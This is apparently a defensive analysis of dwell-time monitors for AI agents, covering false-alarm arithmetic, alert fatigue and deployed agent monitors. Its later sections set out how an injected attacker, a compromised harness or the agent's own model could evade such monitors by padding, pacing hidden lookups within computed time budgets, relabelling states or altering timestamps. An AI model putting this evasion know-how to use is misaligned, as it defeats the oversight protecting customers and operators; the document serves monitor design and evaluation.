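### Rare attacks and Bayes' rule

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) starts with the example of a medical test for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. The test is right 99% of the time, both for people who have the disease and for people who don't. Among a million people, 99 of the 100 who are ill test positive, but so do 9,999 healthy people. Someone who tests positive therefore has about a 1% chance of being ill. The base-rate fallacy is judging the result by the test's accuracy while ignoring how rare the disease is.

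Bayes' rule gives the same answer for alarms. If p is the share of sessions that are compromised, D the detection rate and F the false-alarm rate, then

precision = p × D / [p × D + (1 − p) × F]

Suppose a company's agents handle 100,000 sessions a day, of which 10 are compromised, and the monitor detects 90% of those. It then raises nine true alarms a day. The false alarms come from the other 99,990 sessions.

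| False-alarm rate | False alarms per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5,000 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 8% |
| 0.009% | 9 | 50% |
| 0.001% | 1 | 90% |

The false-alarm rate must fall to about 0.009%, or one normal session in 11,000, before half the alarms are true. Catching more of the compromised sessions hardly helps, because a monitor that caught all ten at a 1% false-alarm rate would still have a precision of only 1%.

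Axelsson's example is a small computer network that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. He treats every ten records as one event, so one event in 50,000 is an intrusion. Even if a monitor detects every intrusion, it can raise false alarms on only about one in 100,000 harmless events if two-thirds of its alarms are to be true. The anomaly detectors whose published results he examined had false-alarm rates at least ten times that high.

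The argument depends on p, which nobody knows for a refund agent. If one session in 100 were compromised, a 1% false-alarm rate would give a precision of 48%. Axelsson also concedes that his assumptions fit some intruders badly. For example, someone using a stolen account may leave traces in many records, which gives an anomaly detector more than one chance to catch the intrusion.

A rate as low as 0.009% is also hard to verify. To be 95% confident that the rate is that low, the company would have to run the monitor on about 33,000 sessions known to be normal without a single false alarm. Sometimes no threshold can achieve such a low rate. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out that if some share of harmless traces gets the highest possible score, any threshold that flags anything will flag at least that share. Suppose the harness cuts off every tool call at 30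 seconds, and one normal session in 500 has a call that reaches this limit. A monitor that scores only tool calls will then either have a false-alarm rate of at least 0.2% or never raise an alarm.

### Twenty tests per session

These rates are per session, but a tail test scores each stay. A threshold of 2.5 flags about 0.3% of normal stays. If a normal session has 20 stays and their lengths are independent, the chance that at least one raises an alarm is 1 − 0.997²⁰, or about 6%. At 100,000 normal sessions a day, nearly 6,000 would raise at least one false alarm.

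The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests. To flag at most 1% of normal sessions, the monitor may flag only 0.05% of stays. For a limit of 0.009% of sessions, that falls to 0.00045% of stays.

Reducing false alarms also makes real anomalies harder to detect. The agent's reads normally average 8 seconds, with a standard deviation of 2 seconds. Suppose hidden instructions make it look up four extra customers, which adds about 6 seconds to one read. The last column gives the chance that this read exceeds the limit.

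| Normal sessions flagged | Shortest read that raises an alarm | Chance of catching the longer read |
|---|---|---|
| About 6% | 14 s | 60% |
| At most 1% | 16 s | 23% |
| At most 0.009% | 18 s | 4% |

The monitor still flags the 41-second read in trace B after the correction, because the read is over all three limits. But the correction removes most of the monitor's ability to detect small changes. The limits are also too low, because slow file servers make very long reads more common than the normal curve predicts.

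A less strict correction, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, limits the share of alarms that are false instead of the chance of any false alarm. It still requires a very low false-alarm rate when anomalous sessions are rare. Suppose each of 100,000 sessions gets one score and half the alarms may be false. With nine true and nine false alarms, the procedure allows a false-alarm rate of 0.5 × 18 / 100,000, which is again 0.009%.

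### Harmless changes that affect many sessions

The calculation above treats every long stay as a separate accident. In practice, many long stays have a common cause.

| Harmless cause | Dwell times that change | Sessions affected together |
|---|---|---|
| Model update | Planning, writing a reply | All sessions after the update |
| Server load | Any state that waits for the model or a tool | All sessions in the busy hours |
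| New tool | Calling a tool | All sessions that use the tool |
| Harder task | Reading, planning | All customers with the same problem |
| Slow approver | Waiting for approval | That employee's whole queue |

Suppose a storage update makes every read 2 seconds longer, and the share of reads lasting 14 seconds or more rises from 0.3% to 4%. If all 20 stays in a session are reads, the share of normal sessions with an alarm rises from 6% to 56%, or 56,000 sessions a day. The Bonferroni correction works even when the tests are dependent, but only if the false-alarm rate for each test is right, and the update has changed that rate for all of them at once.

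A false-alarm rate averaged over a long period can hide days with many false alarms. If a monitor checks 100,000 sessions a day and flags all of them on the one day in 100 when the servers fail, but none on other days, its average false-alarm rate is 1%. Its reviewers still get 100,000 false alarms on the day of the failure.

A burst of identical alarms is at least recognisable. In *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) hypothesise that harmless changes usually trigger one or very few detection rules many times, while an attack with several steps is more likely to trigger different ones. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) found that network detection rules that do not throttle repeated alerts cause analysts significantly more work. A company could therefore merge alarms into a single alert when they concern the same state and begin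 at the same time. But if someone steals customer data on the day of the update, the merged alert may hide the alarm from that session.

### What the remedies cost

Some of these causes are predictable, so the monitor can have a separate baseline for each task and each version of the model, but each baseline needs a lot of data. Setting a limit at the slowest 0.3% requires at least ten normal stays in that range, or about 3,300 normal stays in total. If a shop has 1,000 sessions a day and 1% of them are warranty claims with one read each, collecting 3,300 reads takes 11 months, and the shop will probably have changed its model by then.

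The monitor can also subtract delays that the harness has measured. If 33 of trace B's 41 seconds of reading were spent waiting for storage, the remaining 8 seconds are ordinary. But subtraction also removes any extra time that the attack spends inside a tool. A script that copies the customer database could run for several minutes without changing the corrected dwell time.

Another remedy is to add up evidence over a session instead of judging each stay alone. The next table compares the strictest tail test above with a test on the total time of 20 independent reads. Both flag at most 0.009% of normal sessions.

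| Change | Detected by the tail test | Detected by the total |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 reads 2 s longer on average | 0.2% | 76% |
| One read 6 s longer | 4% | 0.1% |
| One read 33 s longer | 100% | 48% |

Like the running sum described earlier, the total is better at finding small, lasting changes than at finding single long stays. It is also more vulnerable to shared causes. If a busy server gives the reads in each session a correlation of just 0.1, the total's false-alarm rate rises from 0.009% to 1.4%, or from nine false alarms a day to about 1,400.

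A monitor can also accumulate evidence until it has enough to decide. Abraham Wald's sequential test does this by adding up log-likelihood ratios, and *Searching for a Hidden Markov Anomaly over Multiple Processes* describes it as the fastest test for given rates of false alarms and misses. With natural logarithms, its alarm threshold is roughly log(D/F), which is 4.5 for a 1% false-alarm rate and 9.2 for 0.009%. If every read is 2 seconds longer than normal, each adds 0.5 to the total on average, so cutting the false-alarm rate about a hundredfold only doubles the number of reads needed, from about 9 to 18.

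For attacks that continue for a while, accumulation is therefore the most promising answer to the base-rate argument. It does not help against quick attacks, because 18 reads of 10 seconds each take three minutes. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes a similar compromise, "waiting-time policies", instead of acting on every signal or ignoring them all.

Finally, the monitor can combine timing with other signals. Suppose a second check, on the number of records opened, detects 80% of compromised sessions and flags 1% of normal ones. If the monitor raises an alarm only when both checks flag a session, and their errors are independent, the 100,000 sessions produce about 7 true alarms and 10 false ones. Precision rises from 0.9% to 42%, while detection falls from 90% to 72%.

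The two errors are unlikely to be independent, though. A customer with forty past orders makes the agent both read for longer and open many records. If a fifth of the sessions with a false timing alarm also fail the second check, there are 200 false alarms and precision is 3.5%. Timing is best combined with a check whose errors have different causes, such as the bank-account check described earlier.

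Uetz and colleagues tested combinations of weak signals on eight sets of alerts from one company network and four test environments. The signals included an alert's severity, how rare its type was, and how many different types affected the same machine or user. On the ranking measure used in the Sock Shop tests, the combination scored 92%, compared with 87% for the best single signal and 72% for severity alone. None of the signals was a dwell time, so the result supports combining evidence but doesn't show that timing would help.

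### Relearning the baseline

A monitor can avoid many false alarms by relearning what is normal from recent sessions, but it may also learn from any misconduct in them. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) tested this in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* on five simulated agents that asked each other questions, some with answers that changed over time. The monitor tracked how the group's answers shifted.

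The monitor raised repeated false alarms as the agents learned new facts if its limits were fixed after an initial period. Updating the limits from the latest 200 steps avoided most of these. The researchers then made one agent start giving a useless reply, up to 75% of the time. The monitor with updated limits clearly detected this change when it took 10 steps. When it took 800 steps, the limits shifted along with the agents' behaviour and the monitor mostly raised no alarm, although the other agents' answers became less accurate.

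Helm and colleagues also prove that a monitor of this kind can detect a sudden, lasting change only while its window still contains data from before the change. After that, the alarm rate returns to its normal level. Running sums have the same weakness if their baseline comes from recent data. The researchers measured answers, not dwell times, but the reasoning applies to any score compared with a recent average.

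Suppose hidden lookups make the refund agent's average read 0.1 seconds longer every day. After 100 days, reads last 18 seconds instead of 8, which is enough time to look up about seven extra customers per session. But the average read is never more than 1.6 seconds above the average for the previous 30 days. A baseline fixed on the first day would easily reveal the theft, but it would also flag every session after a harmless model update.

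Helm and colleagues conjecture that no monitor can both accept all legitimate change and detect every slow attacker. A shop could ease this trade-off by relearning the baseline only after a change it made itself, keeping the old baseline, and having someone explain the difference between the two. For example, a new model that writes 30% more tokens would explain longer planning but not longer reads. This takes staff time, and an attack already under way during relearning still becomes part of the new baseline.

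Relearning the baseline only from sessions that raised no alarm biases it, because this leaves out the harmless sessions that the monitor wrongly flags. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (Yan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in a system that learns to find false alarms from examples of safe agent sessions. The safe sessions that passed the monitor may not resemble the safe ones it flagged. The loyal customer's sessions would raise an alarm every time because they would never enter the baseline.

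### How many alerts can people review?

Estimates of how many alerts a security team receives vary widely. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) gives a median of roughly 100 a day per organisation and nearly 1,000 in the largest environments, and notes that no standard benchmark exists. A 2026 Ponemon Institute survey found an average of 4,330 a day, according to TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026). A company that sells AI for security teams commissioned the survey. A few very large organisations could raise an average far above a median, and the surveys may also define alerts differently.

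In that survey, seven people handled the alerts and investigated 37% of them. If each worked eight hours a day, they had about two minutes for each alert they investigated. Analysts in a user study reported in *SherAgent* (2026) needed much longer, 10 to 20 minutes for each high-severity alert. SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), which also had a commercial sponsor, calculates that 4,500 alerts a day at 10 minutes each would occupy nearly 94 full-time analysts.

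A 1% false-alarm rate would produce roughly 1,000 alarms a day. If each alarm took 10 to 20 minutes to review, that would require between 21 and 42 people working eight-hour days. The uncorrected tail test would produce nearly 6,000 alarms a day and require at least 120 people. A rate of 0.009% would produce 18, which one person could review in three to six hours.

Even with enough people, reviews may be poor if many of the alarms are false. Axelsson argues that most operators stop trusting an alarm system by the time half its alarms are false, although his evidence comes from power stations and factories. False alarms may also make people worse at recognising real ones. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) describes an earlier study that trained one group on alarms that were 52% real and another on alarms that were 12% real. When both groups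 then judged the same new set of alarms, the first group found more of the real threats and mistook fewer false alarms for real ones.

*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reports that overloaded analysts adopt blanket rules to suppress alerts. According to *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), such exceptions accumulate and persist. After the kettle recall, for example, someone might silence all alarms about three-second approvals and never turn them back on.

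Real security teams can face far worse odds than those of the refund agent. Ndichu and colleagues cite *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, in which Yang, Chen and colleagues found that only about 0.01% of a real operations centre's daily alerts were linked to true attacks.

### False alarms from deployed agent monitors

The most detailed figures for AI agents come from Uber. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that had run there for over ten months and was processing more than 10,000 agent sessions a day. It reads users' prompts, the agent's reasoning and its tool calls, and sends suspicious sessions to human analysts. The analysts judged 34% of these alerts to be real problems and 49% to be false. The other 17% were correct detections of harmless activity, mostly by Uber's own security testers.

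This is much better than the 0.9% in the refund example, partly because the problems were less rare. The most common true alerts were for exposed passwords and other credentials, which turned up so often that analysts could not review all the alerts by hand. Li and colleagues do not report how many alerts the analysts reviewed, so the false-alarm rate per session is unknown.

Long, complicated sessions, such as the analysis of a large codebase, caused most of the false alarms. These are also the sessions in which an agent would spend unusually long reading and planning. A dwell-time alarm added to this monitor might therefore flag the same harmless sessions and not reduce the number of false alarms.

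In a benchmark, the same monitor raised no false alarms on 260 harmless tasks. That result is compatible with a true rate as high as 1.1%, or about 110 false alarms in 10,000 sessions, so it did not rule out the problems seen in use. For other monitors, a large share of alarms are false even on benchmarks. Yan and colleagues examined 510 alarms from established agent monitors in four settings and found that between 39.4% and 57.9% were on safe sessions. Safe and unsafe sessions often had similar scores, so a higher threshold would not have separated them. The share of alarms that are false would probably be greater in deployment, where unsafe sessions are much rarer than in a benchmark.

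Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for individual actions. Auto mode uses a language model to decide whether a coding agent may carry out an action. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, it blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. If errors were independent, a session with 20 harmless actions would have an 8% chance of at least one false block, much like the 20 stays above.

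Both monitors examine the content of what an agent does. No comparable figures appear to exist for a deployed monitor of agents' dwell times.

### A cheap filter followed by closer review

Low precision is a serious problem if every alarm goes straight to a person, but it matters much less if the alarm only decides which sessions get a closer look. A random sample of about 1,000 of the day's 100,000 sessions would include a compromised one roughly once in ten days. The dwell-time monitor, with a precision of 0.9%, flags about the same number of sessions each day, and about nine of them are compromised.

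In auto mode, a fast first stage blocks 8.5% of harmless actions. A slower second stage then reconsiders only the blocked actions, which reduces the figure to 0.4% but also lets more dangerous actions through. On a small set of 52 real cases in which the agent had exceeded its instructions, the share missed rose from 6.6% to 17%.

*SIR-Bench* (2026) tested an AI agent that investigates security alerts. The agent confirmed 97.1% of the true alerts and rejected 73.4% of the false ones. According to the paper, experienced human analysts confirm 85 to 90% and reject 70 to 80%. The next table applies the error rates of both systems to the refund agent's alarms. These rates come from different tasks, so the results are only a rough guide.

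| Stage | True alarms | False alarms | Precision | Human review per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dwell-time filter alone | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% | 168–336 hours |
| With review at *SIR-Bench* rates | 8.7 | 266 | 3% | 46–92 hours |
| With review at auto mode rates | 8 | 47 | 15% | 9–18 hours |

One or two people could handle the remaining alarms in the last row, and the shop would still detect eight of the ten compromised sessions. It would detect far fewer if it instead raised the threshold of a tail test until the false alarms became manageable.

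The second stage needs information that the first did not use. *From Noise to Signal* (Henshaw and Karmakar, 2026) tested several detectors on descriptions of 75 login scenarios. A statistical detector missed 74.5% of the anomalies, and a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, missed 11.8%. The published rates imply that the language model also flagged two of the 24 normal scenarios, while the statistical detector flagged none. A reviewer that wrongly flags 8% of normal sessions would raise too many false alarms to be useful on all 100,000 sessions, but it could remove most of the false alarms from a thousand that the first stage had selected.

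Cost is the main reason to have a filter. In Li and colleagues' benchmark, close review by a language model cost about 2.9 cents per task, so reviewing the 1,009 flagged sessions would cost about 29 dollars a day, and reviewing all 100,000 would cost about 2,900 dollars. A company that can afford to review every session may prefer to, because any attack the filter misses never reaches the second stage. When Li and colleagues removed their first filter, detection rose from 67% to 81%, with two false alarms and a 29% higher cost per task. A dwell-time filter would miss more attacks of some kinds, since it would rarely flag a session in which only the bank account had changed.

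The response to an alarm can also cause little disruption. When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. A person becomes involved only after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. For the refund agent, an unusual dwell time could put the payment on hold while software checks the bank account. A false alarm would then delay the customer by a few seconds.

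## How much effort does it take to evade a dwell-time monitor?

If an attack takes no extra time, as when hidden instructions swap the bank account on a refund, the attacker doesn't need to evade a dwell-time monitor. A slower attack, such as copying customer records, has to fit within the time the agent normally spends in each state. How hard that is depends on how much those times vary and on who controls the agent's pace and the clock. Nobody appears to have measured the difficulty on a working AI agent, but research on older monitors, arithmetic on the refund example and recent tests of how well models track time give a rough idea.

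### Mimicry against monitors of order

An attacker can mimic the normal order of events as well as normal durations. In *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, Wagner and Soto (2002) studied mimicry against monitors that check the order of a program's system calls. They tested pH, which works much like stide.

Wagner and Soto describe the problem with two sets. One contains every sequence of calls that the monitor accepts, and the other every sequence that achieves the attacker's goal. An attacker can evade the monitor exactly when the two sets overlap. The second set is usually huge, because an attacker can pad an attack with calls that have no effect, and Wagner and Soto found that nearly any system call can serve as padding.

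One program searches for call sequences that a monitor would accept but that still carry out an attack. When tested on a known attack against a file-transfer server, it found none at first, because the attack used three calls that no accepted sequence could contain. After the attack was changed to do similar harm without those calls, the program found an accepted sequence of about 135 calls, only eight of which did the attacker's work. The search took a few hours once the software was written.

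A monitor can catch an attack but miss a disguised version with much the same effect. Wagner and Soto did not study how much effort or knowledge a real attacker would need. They used one attack on one program, and they checked the disguised sequence against the baseline without running it on a protected machine.

Padding a trace with extra calls requires almost no effort when the monitor checks only the order of calls, but each extra call adds time. If the monitor also checks durations, the 127 or so extra calls have to fit into the time the program normally takes. A trace must then pass both checks, so the monitor accepts the same traces as before or fewer. However, the duration check adds false alarms of its own. To keep its overall false-alarm rate the same, a company has to loosen the order check, which may let through some attacks that it used to catch.

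Researchers working on embedded systems, the small computers inside other devices, have added timing to their detectors partly for this reason. Lu and Lysecky combine order and timing in *Time and sequence integrated runtime anomaly detection for embedded systems* because existing detectors are susceptible to mimicry. *Statistical Time-based Intrusion Detection in Embedded Systems* splits the time of each operation into several parts and reports better detection with fewer false alarms in tests with seven pieces of malware on a pacemaker and a drone. These machines have far more regular timing than an AI agent, so an attacker can alter it less without being detected.

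### What an evader needs

To stay within normal durations, an evader has to know roughly what they are. Wagner and Soto assume that an attacker can approximate the baseline by running the same software on another machine. That works less well for a refund agent, whose dwell times depend on the shop's servers, prompts and employees. But if an intruder can observe the agent, keeping the baseline secret delays them only briefly. After 20 reads, the intruder knows the average duration to within about half a second. An intruder who estimates the monitor's limit from those 20 reads and stays two standard errors below it gives up about 2 seconds of usable time per read. After 400 reads, that loss falls to less than half a second.

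The evader also needs control over the agent's pace. Lengthening a stay is easier than shortening one, because it only requires waiting. A script using a stolen account could approve a refund in milliseconds but can wait 50 seconds first, and a careless employee can leave the approval screen open while talking to a colleague. Alarms for short stays will therefore mostly catch people and programs that are not trying to evade them.

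Shortening a stay is harder than lengthening it, because the real work still takes time. If the agent needs 8 seconds to read an order and a policy, any hidden lookups add to those 8 seconds. The evader could skip some of the real reading, but then the agent may make mistakes that customers notice. A faster model or server would also shorten the stay, but few attackers can supply one.

Finally, the evader needs enough time overall. Spreading a theft over weeks works only if the stolen password stays valid and nobody finds the hidden instructions.

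### The hidden-time budget

The hidden-time budget is the amount of extra time an attacker can use without raising an alarm. Suppose a session contains 20 reads, each lasting 8 seconds on average with a standard deviation of 2 seconds. The monitor raises an alarm if any read exceeds the mean by more than 2.75 standard deviations, so the limit is 8 + 2.75 × 2 = 13.5 seconds. Since the real work takes 8 seconds on average, the attacker has about 5.5 extra seconds per read, or 110 seconds per session.

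Suppose the monitor applies the same limit to the total time of the 20 reads, which averages 160 seconds. Long and short reads partly cancel out, so the standard deviation of the total is 2 × √20, or about 8.9 seconds, instead of 20 × 2 = 40. The budget is then 2.75 × 8.9, or about 25 seconds for the whole session.

In general, for n stays with standard deviation σ and a limit of k standard deviations, the budgets are

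limit on each stay: n × k × σ

limit on the total: √n × k × σ

Quadrupling the number of reads quadruples the first budget but only doubles the second. The middle row of the table uses a looser limit on each read, set so that both rules flag the same share of normal sessions.

| Limit | Normal sessions flagged | Budget if the evader watches a clock | Budget if the evader adds a fixed amount |
|---|---|---|---|
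| Each read, 2.75 standard deviations | 6% | 110 s | 37 s |
| Each read, 3.62 standard deviations | 0.3% | 145 s | 72 s |
| Total of 20 reads, 2.75 standard deviations | 0.3% | 25 s | 25 s |

The last column is for an evader who cannot tell how long the real work is taking and so adds the same time to every read. It shows the added time that gives an even chance of detection. Adding 5.5 seconds to every read would almost certainly set off an alarm, because some reads are already long. An evader who watches a clock can add more to short reads and less to long ones, which helps a lot when the monitor limits each read but very little when it limits the total.

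Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016) argue in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* that monitors should be judged by how much harm an undetected attacker can do at a given false-alarm rate. They assume that the attacker knows the monitor and always stays below its threshold. In their experiments, tests that accumulate deviations over time limited the harm better than tests of each moment alone, which most earlier papers had used. In one demonstration at a water-treatment testbed, only the accumulating test raised an alarm when a compromised pump kept running while reporting that it was off.

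At 1.4 seconds per extra customer, the 110-second budget allows about 70 lookups per session, after subtracting leftover time too short for another one. The 25-second budget allows 17. These numbers depend on several assumptions:

- The reads are independent. If a busy server gives them a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation of the total rises from 8.9 to 15.2 seconds, and a limit of 2.75 standard deviations leaves 42 seconds instead of 25.
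- Hidden work adds to the dwell time. If the harness can run several lookups at once, four may take no longer than one.
- Each lookup returns one customer. A single query that returns the whole database might take only a few seconds, so the monitor should also count records or tokens.
- The monitor checks only for long stays. An evader who stretched every read to just under 13.5 seconds would use the full 110 seconds, but a test of the average log-likelihood would find 20 such reads extremely unusual.

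An evader can also move the hidden work to a state whose normal duration varies more. If approval waits have a standard deviation of 30 seconds, a limit of 2.75 standard deviations allows about 82 seconds of hidden work in a single wait, more than three times what it allows across all 20 reads. The agent should be idle while it waits, so a complete log would reveal the extra tool calls. Hidden work is harder to detect in shell commands, because their normal durations vary enormously and the log may not show what a script does.

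A state with highly variable dwell times can also weaken a limit on total time. If the monitor adds the approval wait to the 20 reads, the standard deviation of the sum is √(8.9² + 30²), or about 31 seconds, and the budget rises from 25 to 86 seconds. Each state therefore needs its own total. Wagner and Soto recommend making the baseline as minimal and precise as possible, which for dwell times means keeping variable activities separate from regular ones.

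### Three kinds of evader

| Evader | Knowledge of the baseline | Control over pace | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author of injected text | Usually little | Only through the model | Cannot react to the agent's actual timing |
| Attacker who controls the harness | Can observe it | Can add any delay and may write the log | Clocks outside the harness |
| Model that paces itself | Depends on the times it can see | Can wait if it has a suitable tool | Precision over a few seconds |

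An attacker who hides instructions in a customer's attachment writes them before the session begins, without knowing how busy the server will be or how long the real reads will take. The last column of the budget table is therefore the better guide for this attack. The attacker could tell the agent to work at a certain pace, but the result would depend on how well the model judges time. If the agent has to call a tool to wait, the call may also appear in the log, and a refund agent has little reason to make such a call.

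An attacker who controls the harness is much more dangerous because they can watch each stay and add a delay of any length. If the harness also writes the only timestamps, the attacker doesn't need to control the pace and can log a 41-second read as 8 seconds. A dwell-time monitor is useful against this attacker only if its times come from outside the harness.

The third evader is the agent's own model, if it tries to avoid detection without an attacker's help. It would have to estimate how much time has passed and adjust its work accordingly. Until recently, models were very bad at this.

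### Can models keep time?

The basic difficulty, as *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) explains, is that a model processes tokens and cannot directly observe elapsed time or its own speed. The same 200 tokens of code might take 4 seconds on one machine and 20 on another. Across 68 tasks, GPT-5's median estimate of how long it would take was six times too high, and GPT-4o's was nearly four times too high. After one ten-minute task, GPT-4o estimated that it had taken 30 seconds.

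Older models often failed to account for elapsed time even when given time stamps. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 18 models would repeat a lookup once enough time had passed for the earlier answer to be out of date. It compared the models' choices with those of human annotators on a scale where guessing scores 50%. The best model scored slightly above 55% without time stamps, and none exceeded 65% with them. In one family of models, fewer than 4% of the written reasoning traces mentioned a time stamp.

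That test measured decisions about tools, not pacing, and the weakness came partly from training. Reminding the models that time passes had little effect, but Cheng and colleagues achieved large gains by training small open models on examples of good decisions.

Newer models can time their work considerably better. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave agents 222 tasks and asked them to work for a set time, from about a minute to 60 hours. GPT-6 Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of its runs, compared with 39% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 4% for Fable 5.1. Most of the gap between Astra and Fable remained when each ran in the other's harness, so it came mainly from the models.

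Fable mostly took as long as the task needed, whatever duration was requested, and may have prioritised finishing the task, so its 4% does not establish that it cannot keep time. In one case it had 75 seconds for a chemistry question, thought for ten minutes before first checking the clock, and answered after 15 minutes. When it had time cues, it could estimate fairly accurately afterwards how long a run had taken.

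Astra's accuracy would be borderline for evading the limit on the refund agent's total reading time, which averages 160 seconds and may run over by about 25 seconds. Finishing within 5% of the average would mean an error of at most 8 seconds, well inside the limit. But Astra often ran late on short requests, and its late runs overran by a median of 15%. For a 160-second total, that is 24 seconds, almost all of the allowed 25.

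Pacing a single read would be even harder. No request in the study was shorter than a minute, while a normal read lasts 8 seconds. In one test setup, Astra's median step took 25 seconds at the highest reasoning setting. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko conclude that agents cannot control the wall-clock time of their answers and outputs, although they can check a clock and decide whether to continue.

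The results also fit the asymmetry between waiting and hurrying. Astra finished late in 34% of runs and early in only 3%. In 14 of the 158 runs whose transcripts the researchers could classify, the agent ran an explicit sleep after it appeared to have finished. The researchers stress that sleeping is not evidence that the agent was trying to evade a monitor, since it had been told to work for the full time.

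Hiding the time from the agent might make pacing harder. When the researchers removed time stamps and other time cues from finished runs, Sol's typical error in estimating their length grew from a factor of 1.07 to 5.38, and Fable's and Astra's errors reached a factor of about 2.6. But most of Sol's and Astra's error came from short question-answering runs, and on the other tasks the factors were between 1.4 and 2.0. Time cues are also hard to remove completely. Every transcript the researchers examined contained some, such as the durations of tool calls, and an agent that has to meet deadlines needs them.

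Models will probably get better at pacing themselves for legitimate reasons. *Timely Machine* (2026) argues that awareness of time should be an intrinsic capability, because tool delays mean that an agent can no longer judge its total time from the number of tokens it writes. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko call control over time dual-use. They cite a public investigation of agents that used an external "heartbeat" to probe when their runs would end. These agents are believed to come from internal OpenAI runs. A monitor that relies on models being unable to pace themselves may therefore not work for long.

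### Three experts who doubt timing

Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, asked how outsiders could detect AI systems that operate beyond human control. They interviewed a cybersecurity professional, a threat-modelling researcher and an AI safety researcher about behavioural signs. All three doubted that timing could be a reliable primary signal, each for a different reason.

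The cybersecurity professional described an arms race in which defenders looked for suspiciously regular activity, attackers began to randomise their timing in response, and defenders then tried to identify the randomising algorithms. This is a strong objection to any rule based only on regularity, because random delays can hide a rhythm. The objection is weaker when an attack needs extra time, since random delays cannot shorten a 14-second read. In the browsing experiment with random delays, retraining the classifier also recovered most of its accuracy.

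Acting like a human would not help the refund agent evade its monitor, which compares the agent with its own past behaviour. The agent is supposed to be an AI, and it works whenever a customer writes. The threat-modelling researcher expected a rogue AI to imitate human schedules by working during the day and pausing overnight, which would defeat a different kind of monitor, one that looks for activity at 3 a.m.

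The safety researcher argued that there may be no difference to detect, because an agent with unlimited time could divide a large task into ordinary steps. His argument applies most directly to dwell times. It holds for a slow theft that adds one lookup to an occasional session, but it is weaker if the agent is in a hurry or if customers determine the number of sessions. Hidden steps then have to lengthen stays or add new ones to existing sessions, and a count of steps may reveal them even if each one takes a normal time.

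Bollinger and colleagues rate timing as easy to mimic. The three experts they interviewed considered outputs more reliable, especially signs that a system had done far more than its task required. The interviews provide informed opinion rather than experimental evidence, and they mainly concern how to distinguish autonomous AI from people using AI. A company that monitors its own agent has an easier problem because it has a baseline for comparison.

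A security engineer interviewed for another part of the study said that years of attempts to flag abnormal server or browser behaviour automatically had "never really succeeded", and that hand-written signatures of known threats had worked better. His objection applies equally to dwell-time monitors, even those with a good baseline.

The experts seem right that timing should not be the primary signal, but "easy to mimic" is too strong as a general description. Mimicry is easy when an attacker only has to wait, but it takes much more effort when the attacker has a lot of work to hide.

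### What slowing an attacker down is worth

Even a monitor that never catches a careful attacker can force that attacker to work slowly. Suppose someone wants the records of 10,000 customers. At 1.4 seconds each, copying them takes just under four hours, which could fit in one session if there were no monitor. An attacker who can use ten sessions a day and wants to avoid an alarm would need about 14 days at 70 lookups per session, or 59 days at the 17 lookups that the limit on the total allows.

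During that time, other defences have more chances to work. If a separate content check has an independent 1% chance of flagging each affected session, it has a 76% chance of flagging at least one in 143 sessions and a 99.7% chance in 588. The shop may also change a password or update the agent, which could end the attack even if nobody has detected it.

Adding up reading times over many sessions would slow the theft further, but only to a point, because servers change too and a monitor has to tolerate some drift. If it ignores changes of up to half a second in the average read, an attacker can use 10 seconds in every session indefinitely. That is enough for seven lookups, so stealing the 10,000 records would take 143 days.

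The benefit is much smaller if the attacker controls more sessions. At a shop with 1,000 sessions a day, an attacker who has taken over the harness could use all of them and finish in about 14 hours, even at 17 lookups per session. Slowing down also matters little to an attacker who wants only one valuable record or one fraudulent refund.

A defender can also impose delays. The pH monitor slows a program down when it makes unusual calls, and the delay doubles with each mismatch among the last 128 calls, so ten mismatches multiply it by 1,024. A harness could slow a suspicious agent in a similar way, but it would have to record the added delay separately. Otherwise, the monitor's own response would make the agent's next stay in a state look abnormal.

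### Clocks outside the agent's reach

All these estimates assume that the recorded times are accurate. An agent that can run commands on the machine storing its log may be able to change the timestamps. Tamper-evident storage reveals changes made after an entry is written, but not a time that was false when the harness wrote it.

The AgentTime experiments used a better arrangement. Each agent worked inside a container, an isolated environment on a rented machine, while a supervisor process outside the container timed it from when it received the task until its session ended. The supervisor used a monotonic clock, which only moves forward and ignores changes to the computer's date and time. The agent could check the time inside the container but could not see or change the recorded duration.

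That timer measured only the whole session, while a dwell-time monitor needs times for each state. The refund agent's database server, model provider and payment service could each record when a request arrived and when the answer left. If the harness reports an 8-second read but the database received requests over 41 seconds, something is wrong. The monitor should take the start and end times of an interval from the same clock where possible. If they come from two servers whose clocks differ by half a second, every measurement will be wrong by that amount.

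Clocks outside the harness miss some activity, such as other code the harness runs between two requests. An attacker who cannot change the times may still change the state labels, for example by reporting a long read as an approval wait, where long stays are normal. The approval system should therefore keep its own record of when it showed the refund to the employee and when the employee clicked.
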